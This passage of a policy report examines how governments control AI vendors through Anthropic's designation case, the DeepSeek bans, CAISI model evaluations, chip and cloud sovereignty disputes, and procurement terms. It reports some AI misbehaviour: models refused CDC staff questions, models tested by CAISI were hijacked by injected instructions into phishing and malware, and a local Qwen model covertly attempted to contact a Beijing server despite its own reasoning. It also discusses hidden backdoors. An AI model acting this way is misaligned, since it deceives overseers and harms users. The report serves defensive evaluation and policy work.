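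The government's best answer is that meeting the definition is only the first step. The head of the agency must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Exclusion isn't necessary when the agency knows about a vendor's refusal and accepts it. Anthropic differed from its competitors because it was in an active dispute with the Department over what the model should do, described its limits as essential, and could build them into the next version. Excluding a good supplier also hurts the agency, which gives it a practical reason to use the power sparingly.

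Anthropic's best answer is that these later steps are weak protection. The official who wants the contract term also decides whether the exclusion is necessary. Courts then defer to him on security, and after this ruling they may excuse him for not hearing the company first. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no more dangerous than anyone else's, so the company was distinguished by its position in a negotiation. A competitor could end up in the same position by rejecting one clause. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic says that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

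Anthropic is right about the definition, but the phrase exaggerates its practical effect, because an agency still has to make the findings and defend them in court. The protection this requirement gives will depend on how closely judges examine the findings, and the majority did not examine Hegseth's very closely.

The court could have read "manipulate" more narrowly, to cover only changes that a supplier conceals from its customer. That reading would still cover a vendor with noble intentions that secretly trained a model to fail at certain missions, which is what the Department eventually said it feared. It would exclude refusals that the vendor had disclosed. The court would then have had to ask how likely Anthropic was to alter Claude secretly, and the Department had little evidence on that.

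### What contractors have to do

The rulings leave contractors under a ban that is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced but still broad. After the formal determination, the Department's chief information officer prohibited contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Department. A shipbuilder, for example, might use Claude to write code for a Navy system, to plan production at a civilian yard, and to answer its staff's questions about pensions. The order forbids the first use. It doesn't cover the other two as long as they aren't part of the Department's work, and Lin struck down the wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

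The boundary is less clear in practice. A contractor may not know that a subcontractor's software sends requests to Claude, or an engineer may use one account for both military and civilian projects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies relying on Anthropic's models risk breach of contract and disruption to their services. The firm also notes that the government "only had to win once", because the California ruling does little for a contractor while the other designation still forbids the same use.

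Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit early in the case that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By October it said it had lost billions in business. These are the company's own figures, and they help its case, but even suppliers who doubt the exact amount can see that a dispute with the Department could be expensive.

*DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. Seventeen former national security officials, who served in administrations of both parties, argue in a brief that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

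It is too early to know whether vendors will respond in this way. If they do, the threat of designation could make the Department less secure. A vendor that risks a designation by announcing a restriction has a reason not to disclose what its model won't do, so the Department is more likely to discover a refusal during an operation.

### The position in December 2026

The Section 4713 designation remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September, so contractors must obey it unless a later ruling or the Department lifts it.

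On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court (en banc). It argues that the majority misread the statute, that Hegseth bypassed the required notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. A week later the former officials filed their brief, which points out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination and says that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext".

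The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reports. That is hard to accept because the majority's definition covers so many suppliers, though the government can say that no agency has yet used the definition against anyone else over an open restriction.

Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small basis for a forecast, and the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

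It is unclear whether the government appealed the California judgment. It had 60 days to do so, which would have ended in late October if the court entered judgment on the day of the order. CNA's report of 13 October mentioned no appeal, and on 13 November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the ruling as a clear win for Anthropic, but neither account rules out an appeal. The government's April appeal concerned only the temporary injunction, which the final judgment replaced. Even if the California judgment stands, it can't lift the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court can review.

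## Foreign suppliers and the same fear in other countries

The 2018 act that contains Section 4713 also lets officials exclude a supplier from a group of agencies at once. A multi-agency council investigates the supplier and makes a recommendation, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The heads of Homeland Security, the Department and national intelligence then each decide whether to exclude the supplier from the systems they oversee, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. In 2026 all three used this power against DeepSeek.

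A government that buys from a foreign vendor also has to consider the vendor's home government, which may be able to order the company to hand over data, withdraw a service or alter a product. American, Chinese and European officials have all raised this fear about one another's suppliers, usually without having found a hidden control.

### How the United States excluded DeepSeek

The first restrictions on DeepSeek were on access to the service. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Virginia's governor banned it from state devices and networks on 11 February (Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*). Allied governments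 acted in the same weeks. Australia ordered DeepSeek off government devices, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it over concerns about data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

A device ban stops an official from opening the DeepSeek app, but a contractor can still download the model's weights and build them into a product with another name.

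Congress went further in December 2025 with Section 1532 of the annual defence act. The section forbids the Department to use or buy AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. According to ETO, which tracks AI legislation, the section also sets a 30-day deadline for removing this AI, bars contractors from using it in work for the Department, and allows case-by-case waivers.

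Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order for civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". They can request exceptions for critical work. Contractors must report DeepSeek within three business days of finding it in anything they supply or use to perform a civilian contract (The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)).

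The Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders that give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The first order under this part of the act, which excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence systems in September 2025, also gave no reason, according to The National Law Review. Outsiders can't tell whether such an order is based on a secret technical finding or only on where the supplier is located.

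The statute and all three orders were in force in November 2026. Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek.

### Three fears in one order

Mullin gave several reasons, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to company infrastructure. The company collects personal information when people create accounts, and users could send sensitive data to China in the prompts they type into its applications. Mullin added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and he cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

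A government can check the concern about data without studying the model. DeepSeek's privacy policy and the location of its servers show that what users enter into its hosted service goes to China, where Chinese law determines who may demand it.

Testers can measure bias and weak security in a model. A model may repeat a government's propaganda or follow an attacker's instructions too readily, whether or not its developer intended it.

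Hidden control would also require someone to have deliberately trained the model to act for the developer or the state, probably under conditions that only they know. The sentence about malware is the closest to such an allegation, but it describes only a possibility. A flaw in a phone app is not evidence about the model's weights.

| Ground | What would establish it | Does running the weights locally remove it? |
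|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | The location of the servers, network logs, the vendor's privacy policy | Yes, if the network blocks outgoing connections |
| Bias or weak security | Repeated tests of the model's answers and actions | No, though the customer can retrain the model or add filters |
| Hidden control | A working trigger, with evidence of who planted it and why | No, though isolation limits the damage |

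American officials also accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of this in September 2026. The accusation concerns copying rather than control, and Bot Mutiny notes that Mullin's order doesn't cite it.

### What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured

The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

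To test for agent hijacking, the evaluators gave a model tools and a task, then exposed it to malicious instructions meant to divert it. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

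These are serious weaknesses in a model that will read an agency's email. But anyone who can get a message to the model can exploit them, including criminals and China's rivals. A state that wanted secret control of an American agency's software would prefer a weakness that only it could use.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI companies, so a buyer in a third country might want to repeat the tests. Several findings in CAISI's later reports favour Chinese models, which is some reassurance that its testing isn't biased.

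CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measured how closely the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tested the model only in English would have badly underestimated its slant when analysts used it on Chinese documents.

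The April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) found that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had made V4 look equal to models only two months old, which is a good reason for buyers to choose their own tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more relevant to security. The evaluators hid attacks in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other openly available models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks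 that involved building a working attack.

In the newest of these tests, in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. These results are about what users could do with the model, so they don't show whether Moonshot could use it against them.

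CAISI reported no backdoor in any of these models, but this is weak evidence that they have none, because none of its published tests searched for hidden triggers. The tests measured capability, resistance to attack, refusals and political slant. In a joint report with the House's committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is equally true of American models.

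### What changes when a customer runs the weights itself

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled, rather than using the companies' services. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the 2025 tests also used local copies. So the hijackings and the propaganda all occurred without DeepSeek receiving any prompts.

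Running the weights locally changes where prompts go, but any bias, weakness or backdoor comes with the weights.

A customer with the weights can at least try to change a model's behaviour. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. A second model, distilled from the first by training on its outputs, answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. But removing a known bias is much easier than removing a backdoor nobody has found.

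Running a model on local computers doesn't guarantee that data stays there if the model can use tools. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, reported that a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model's written reasoning had ruled out using external tools before it made the attempt. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

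Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. A busy service could still produce a fair number:

10,000,000 actions a week × 1/100,000 = 100 attempts a week

Outside researchers offered an innocent explanation, that the model could have learned to save files to Alibaba's cloud if Alibaba trained it in thousands of practice environments that stored files there (The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*). Cohere itself said it couldn't establish intent. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a private finding that another Qwen model wrote weaker code for a US defence contractor, and the same doubt about intent applies there. Whatever the motive in the Beijing case, an agency has to block outgoing connections as well as own the server.

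The civilian order makes no allowance for any of this. It covers products built on DeepSeek's models, so an American company's product could fall under it even if the company runs the weights in Virginia and has trained the bias away. The rule is clear in principle but hard to apply. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by Cisco on how country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product is built on. To apply it, an agency would need provenance records that few suppliers keep.

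### Nvidia's chips in China

Chinese officials have made a similar accusation about American hardware. Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for China to stay within US export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents.

The regulator published no test of an H20. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. So its evidence was about what the United States might require and what Nvidia might be able to build.

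Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile states would find and use them. He was arguing against Washington as much as Beijing. Nvidia has a large commercial interest in being believed, and a chip's circuits are nearly as hard for a customer to read as a model's weights. But a regulator that had found a backdoor would have had good reason to show it.

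The Chinese government also had an economic motive, since it wants companies to buy domestic chips. In the weeks after the summons, officials discouraged firms from buying the H20.

The American proposals were real. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad, in order to catch smuggling. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes time t, and signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, then the chip's distance from the server is at most

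200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, though not which building it was in.

This check by itself can't stop or alter a chip, but it could become part of a kill switch if a later rule required chips that failed it to stop working. A Chinese buyer can reasonably worry about such a rule, because the government that would make it already limits which chips he may have. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that could report a chip's location, but made it optional for the data centre's operator and said the software couldn't control the hardware.

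### The prosecutor's email

In the European case, someone did lose access to a service. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally bar US companies and citizens from providing services to the sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

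Microsoft gave a different account. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself.

In both accounts, Khan lost his Microsoft email and the rest of the court kept theirs. It is unclear from them who cut off his access, and whether the court would have done so without pressure from Microsoft. The answers hardly matter to a European ministry, because either way an order from Washington led to an official in the Netherlands losing his email. This required no backdoor, since closing an account is an ordinary function of a hosted service.

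A month later Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Later in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

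The European Commission turned this concern into purchasing criteria. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written for a tender worth up to €180 million, grades each bidder on eight objectives. The supply chain carries the most weight, at 20%. Ownership and strategic control, independent operation, and open technology count for 15% each. Legal jurisdiction, control of data and AI, and security count for 10% each, and environmental sustainability counts for 5%.

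Each bidder gets a level from 0 to 4 on each objective. Level 0 means control lies entirely outside the EU, and level 4 means the service has no critical dependence on anyone outside it. The buyer sets minimum levels that every bidder must meet, then uses the weighted score to help rank the bidders that meet them. An American company can improve its score by hiring European staff and storing data in Europe, but it remains subject to American law. The criteria don't require proof that a provider has ever misused its position.

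A European company that hosts an American AI model would also get mixed results, because it would still depend on the vendor for new versions.

### Updates and spare parts for the F-35

European governments had similar doubts in March 2025 about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of them fly. The United States had just paused intelligence support for Ukraine, and newspapers asked whether it could also switch off its allies' jets. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication such a thing was possible and that the F-35 was not remote-controlled.

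Nobody has shown that the F-35 has a kill switch, but the United States has considerable power over the aircraft without one. The F-35 identifies enemy radars using mission data files, which specialists prepare largely at American facilities and have to revise as the enemy's equipment changes. Maintenance crews use an American logistics system, and spare parts come from a shared pool that the US government owns.

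If these stopped, every aircraft would still fly the next morning. The fleet would shrink as parts wore out. Suppose a country has 40 aircraft and each month without new parts grounds 5% of those still flying. After a year it would have

40 × 0.95^12 ≈ 22

The 5% is invented, and stocks of parts would delay the decline. Meanwhile the remaining aircraft would recognise fewer of the radars around them.

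An agency running an American model on an isolated network faces a similar decline if the vendor withholds new versions. The decline is slower than a shut-off, so the agency has time to negotiate or find a replacement. Withholding new versions is also a much more reliable option for the vendor than a shut-off, because it only has to stop supplying them.

### The buses in the mine

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses for remote access in 2025. It took them into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined how each communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

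Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus directly over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus couldn't receive software updates remotely. Ruter also found that the cameras inside the Yutong bus weren't connected to the internet, which ruled out the fear that they were sending passengers' images to China.

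The testers found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and many Western vehicles can also be updated remotely. The test covered only two buses of different ages, so it can't show that Chinese manufacturers in general build in more remote access than European ones. Yutong said it complied with local law and used the data for maintenance and improvement.

The discovery was still useful because it concerned a particular connection, which Ruter could cut by removing the bus's SIM card. Ruter also planned stricter security requirements for future purchases and a way to inspect updates before they reached the vehicles.

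A buyer of an AI model can copy part of this method by putting the server on a closed network and recording every connection it attempts, but this would not reveal a backdoor trained into the model.

### Findings, jurisdiction and trust

| Case | Technical finding | Main basis of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek's app | Data go to servers in China; flaws in the phone app | Chinese law, supported by the findings |
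| Exclusion of DeepSeek's models | Weak security and political bias in 2025; no backdoor reported | The developer's jurisdiction |
| China's complaint about the H20 | None published | US proposals and distrust of the US government |
| European cloud criteria | None needed | US legal power over providers, which the sanctions on Khan illustrated |
| Doubts about the F-35 | Dependence on updates and parts; no switch found | Trust in the US government |
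| Oslo's buses | Remote access to updates and power systems | The test itself |

Only Ruter based its judgment mainly on a technical finding about control. The findings about DeepSeek's security were real, but they don't explain the scope of the exclusion. Congress barred the Department from using AI from four countries and did not require a test, so GLM-5.2 is excluded despite its better results against hijacking.

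Judging a supplier by its jurisdiction can still be sound, because a country's laws are easier to interpret than a model's weights and apply to the next version as well as the current one. Waiting for proof can also be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a congressional committee warned about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models may be harder to remove, since anyone can copy, adapt and rename them.

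But this reasoning applies equally to every company in a country, however honest, and to American vendors in Europe as much as to Chinese ones in America. It also leaves the supplier no way to fix the problem. Yutong could offer buses without remote access to the battery, but DeepSeek would still be subject to Chinese law if it published a safer model. Jurisdiction also doesn't explain why the Department excluded Anthropic, an American company. Officials there had to rely on distrust of the company itself.

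## Procurement terms that limit vendor control

A government can remove the risk by excluding a supplier, but it then loses the product. Contract terms can reduce the risk while letting the government keep using the model. Some terms take away the vendor's ability to act, for example by requiring the model to run on a network the vendor can't reach. Others are promises that give the government a remedy if the vendor breaks them but don't make a breach impossible.

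### Nine terms and the channels they close

| Term | What it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right to all lawful uses | The usage policy | Trained refusals, unless the vendor also agrees to retrain the model |
| Notice and approval of changes | Unannounced updates, instructions and filters | Changes the vendor conceals |
| Fixed version for a set period | Unwanted updates, and threats to withhold the next one | Anything already in the weights; slow repairs |
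| Acceptance tests with a right to reject | Updates that perform badly or refuse too often | Triggers the tests miss |
| Disclosure of built-in restrictions | Surprise refusals that the vendor could have predicted | Refusals it can't predict or chooses to hide |
| No remote access | Shutting off or altering a running model | New versions the customer installs |
| Weights held by the customer or in escrow | Cut-off, including after the contract ends | Ageing of the model |
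| Several interchangeable suppliers | Cut-off, and the bargaining power that comes from dependence | Faults the suppliers share |
| Funded exit period | Sudden withdrawal | A vendor that breaks the contract or goes out of business |

None of these terms rules out hidden behaviour. Acceptance tests make the agency less likely to install a model that has it, and a second supplier lets the agency check one model against another. For example, one vendor's model could review code that another vendor's model wrote, so a saboteur would usually need a backdoor in both. But vendors train on much of the same public text, so a single poisoned source could affect both models.

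The terms also depend on one another. A right to reject an update helps little if the vendor retires the old version the same week or the old version's licence has lapsed. The notice period also has to be longer than the tests take. If evaluators need six weeks and the vendor gives 30 days' notice before retiring the old version, the agency has to use an untested model for 12 days or go without one.

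### What the White House requires of civilian agencies

The White House budget office writes general purchasing rules for federal agencies. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, told agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". They should set licensing rights with that in mind and make sure the components needed to run and monitor a system stay available "for as long as it may be necessary". An agency could meet the availability requirement with a copy of the weights in escrow, a long licence, or just a vendor's promise to keep hosting the model. The rules apply to solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum and to later contract extensions, so an older contract can remain exempt until it comes up for renewal.

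A second memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed in December. It carries out an executive order against ideological bias in the government's language models, but several of its requirements are also relevant to vendor control. An agency buying a language model must ask for the usage policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The agency may also ask for the vendor's system instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.

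An agency that asked for all of this would learn about most of the restrictions a vendor knows it has imposed. If it asked only for the mandatory items, it would get the contractual limits and a general description of the model, which might not have warned the CDC that Claude would refuse its staff's questions. The vendor also supplies most of the evidence. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

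The executive order is more lenient toward open restrictions than the D.C. Circuit, which held that they can count as manipulation under Section 4713. The order forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, but it makes an exception for judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", which gives vendors a reason to disclose them.

Neither memorandum binds purchases for national security systems, though the December memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The December memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 called for a security framework for the AI the Department buys, covering risks such as insider threats, data poisoning and tampering.

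### The General Services Administration's two drafts

In March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a proposed clause for AI contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also said that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

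The next sentence of the draft weakened this considerably by exempting the vendor from having to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would have had to remove a filter or instruction that enforced its own policy, but could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the weights. The clause would therefore have removed contractual bans like Anthropic's two but left in place the kind of restriction that the D.C. Circuit later held against the company.

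The draft also gave agencies rights over updates and testing. Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. The agency could run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, keep the test questions secret, and suspend use of the system until the contractor fixed a problem.

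Industry objected to the clause. GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the next update to its standing contracts with vendors, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Contractors would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. The draft also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to use models from companies under US control as much as possible.

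The June draft requires 30 days' written notice before a contractor adds, replaces or materially changes a model. A contractor that discovers that a change has made the model less accurate or more biased, or has weakened its safeguards, must report it within seven days. These terms give the agency notice of a change but no right to refuse it. They also depend on the vendor's honesty, since a company that is secretly corrupting its model is unlikely to report it. GSA asked for comments on whether the clause deals with foreign owners who might covertly change a model.

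GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents the June text as a proposal, with comments due by 3 August. GSA said it might later adopt a clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation, which is a quicker departure from the standard purchasing rules.

### Contractors who don't control the model

The agency often signs with a contractor that doesn't make the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's duties reach developers and operators who may not be parties to the main contract. The contractor has to pass those duties on to them.

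The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, says this won't work. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that the big model developers won't negotiate their standard terms, and that a contractor may learn of a change only from the developer's published release notes. The association wants contractors to have to give notice only of changes they know about or could reasonably discover. The draft clause already requires only "reasonable efforts" from contractors over changes of model version.

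The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the problem they raise is real. The Department got Claude through Anthropic's partners, and a promise from one of those partners could not have bound Anthropic. But if GSA accepted the Coalition's wording, an agency might have no claim against anyone when an update broke its system, because the contractor hadn't known about the update and the developer had promised nothing.

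The Coalition also suggests a better solution, in which GSA would negotiate government terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that have accepted them. Contractors would then choose from that list. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small software company, and the developer would owe its duties directly to the government.

### What OpenAI and Google kept

Only parts of the Department's agreements with Anthropic's competitors are public, mostly through company statements and press reports. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026, just after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic. Its published terms allow use for all lawful purposes and refer to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

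OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of their safety training and filters, and have its own security-cleared staff involved. It expected to run and update classifiers, programs that would check whether anyone had used the models in ways that crossed its limits. If this is accurate, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but has more technical control over the Department's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

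Google's agreement followed in April. The Information, a technology news site, reported that it allows use for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. According to the reported text, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. This last term addresses a commander's fear that the model will refuse a request at a bad moment more directly than a right to all lawful uses does, because it covers how the model behaves as well as what the customer may ask it to do.

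Much less is known about the terms for updates, such as whether the Department can reject a new version or how long a vendor must keep the old one available. These terms matter more to the "model poisoning" argument than the wording on lawful use does, because a vendor can accept that wording and still deliver a corrupted file.

### Putting the weights in escrow

Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model. The escrow agent should load the deposit on suitable computers, run the agency's acceptance tests and compare hashes with the version in service.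 Without these checks, the agency might not discover that the deposit is unusable until an emergency.

Vendors have a good reason to resist putting model weights in escrow, because a thief who copies the weights gets the company's most valuable product and can train away its safeguards. If each site that holds a copy has a 1% chance a year of having it stolen, adding an escrow vault as a third site raises the yearly risk of a theft from about 2% to about 3%. The real increase might be smaller, because an escrow vault, unlike a site that serves customers, can stay offline.

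Encryption can reduce the risk further. The vendor encrypts the deposit with a secret number k, picks another random number a, and calculates

f(x) = k + a·x

It keeps f(1), gives f(2) to the agency and gives f(3) to the escrow agent, then destroys its own copy of k. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, so that one value reveals nothing about k.) Any two of the three can recover the key. The agency and the agent, for instance, can calculate

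k = 3·f(2) − 2·f(3)

A thief who broke into the vault and took the agent's number would still have only an encrypted file. The vendor also couldn't block a release that the agency and the agent both considered justified.

The hardest part of an escrow agreement to negotiate is the list of events that trigger a release. Bankruptcy is uncontroversial. If the list also included a vendor's refusal to support a lawful use, the escrow would have much the same effect as an "all lawful uses" clause, and a company with Anthropic's views would probably refuse to sign.

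Current civilian policy discourages agencies from demanding model weights. Vought's December memorandum advises agencies to avoid doing so where practicable, and the June draft exempts weights from disclosure. Escrow fits both documents better than handing over the weights, since the agency receives them only if a trigger occurs. But the agency would have to keep enough computers and skilled staff available to run the model, for an event that may never happen.

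### The 180 days and the price of a substitute

The Department set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which shows that officials did not expect to replace a deeply embedded model in a few weeks. The actual work may have taken more or less time.

Civilian agencies were faster both to drop Claude and to restore it. They lost it within days of the president's order, and after the California injunction GSA announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's technology "to the status quo", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). This covered GSA's own chat service, other systems connected to Claude, and the catalogue agencies buy from. A targeting or intelligence system on a classified network takes longer to switch because the replacement needs security approval as well as new tests.

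A substitute is ready only if the agency has done this work in advance. Suppose a system saves an agency $1 million a month. Without preparation, replacing its model takes six months, and with a tested substitute it takes one. The substitute therefore avoids a loss of $5 million when a vendor leaves suddenly. If it costs $500,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a sudden departure exceeds

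$500,000 / $5,000,000 = 10%

The figures are invented, and the loss in a war could be far greater than wasted staff time. But the example shows why an agency might keep a substitute model for a few critical systems and not for its office chatbot. The agency could also send a small share of routine work to the substitute all year, which would keep staff familiar with it and reveal when an update had made it worse.

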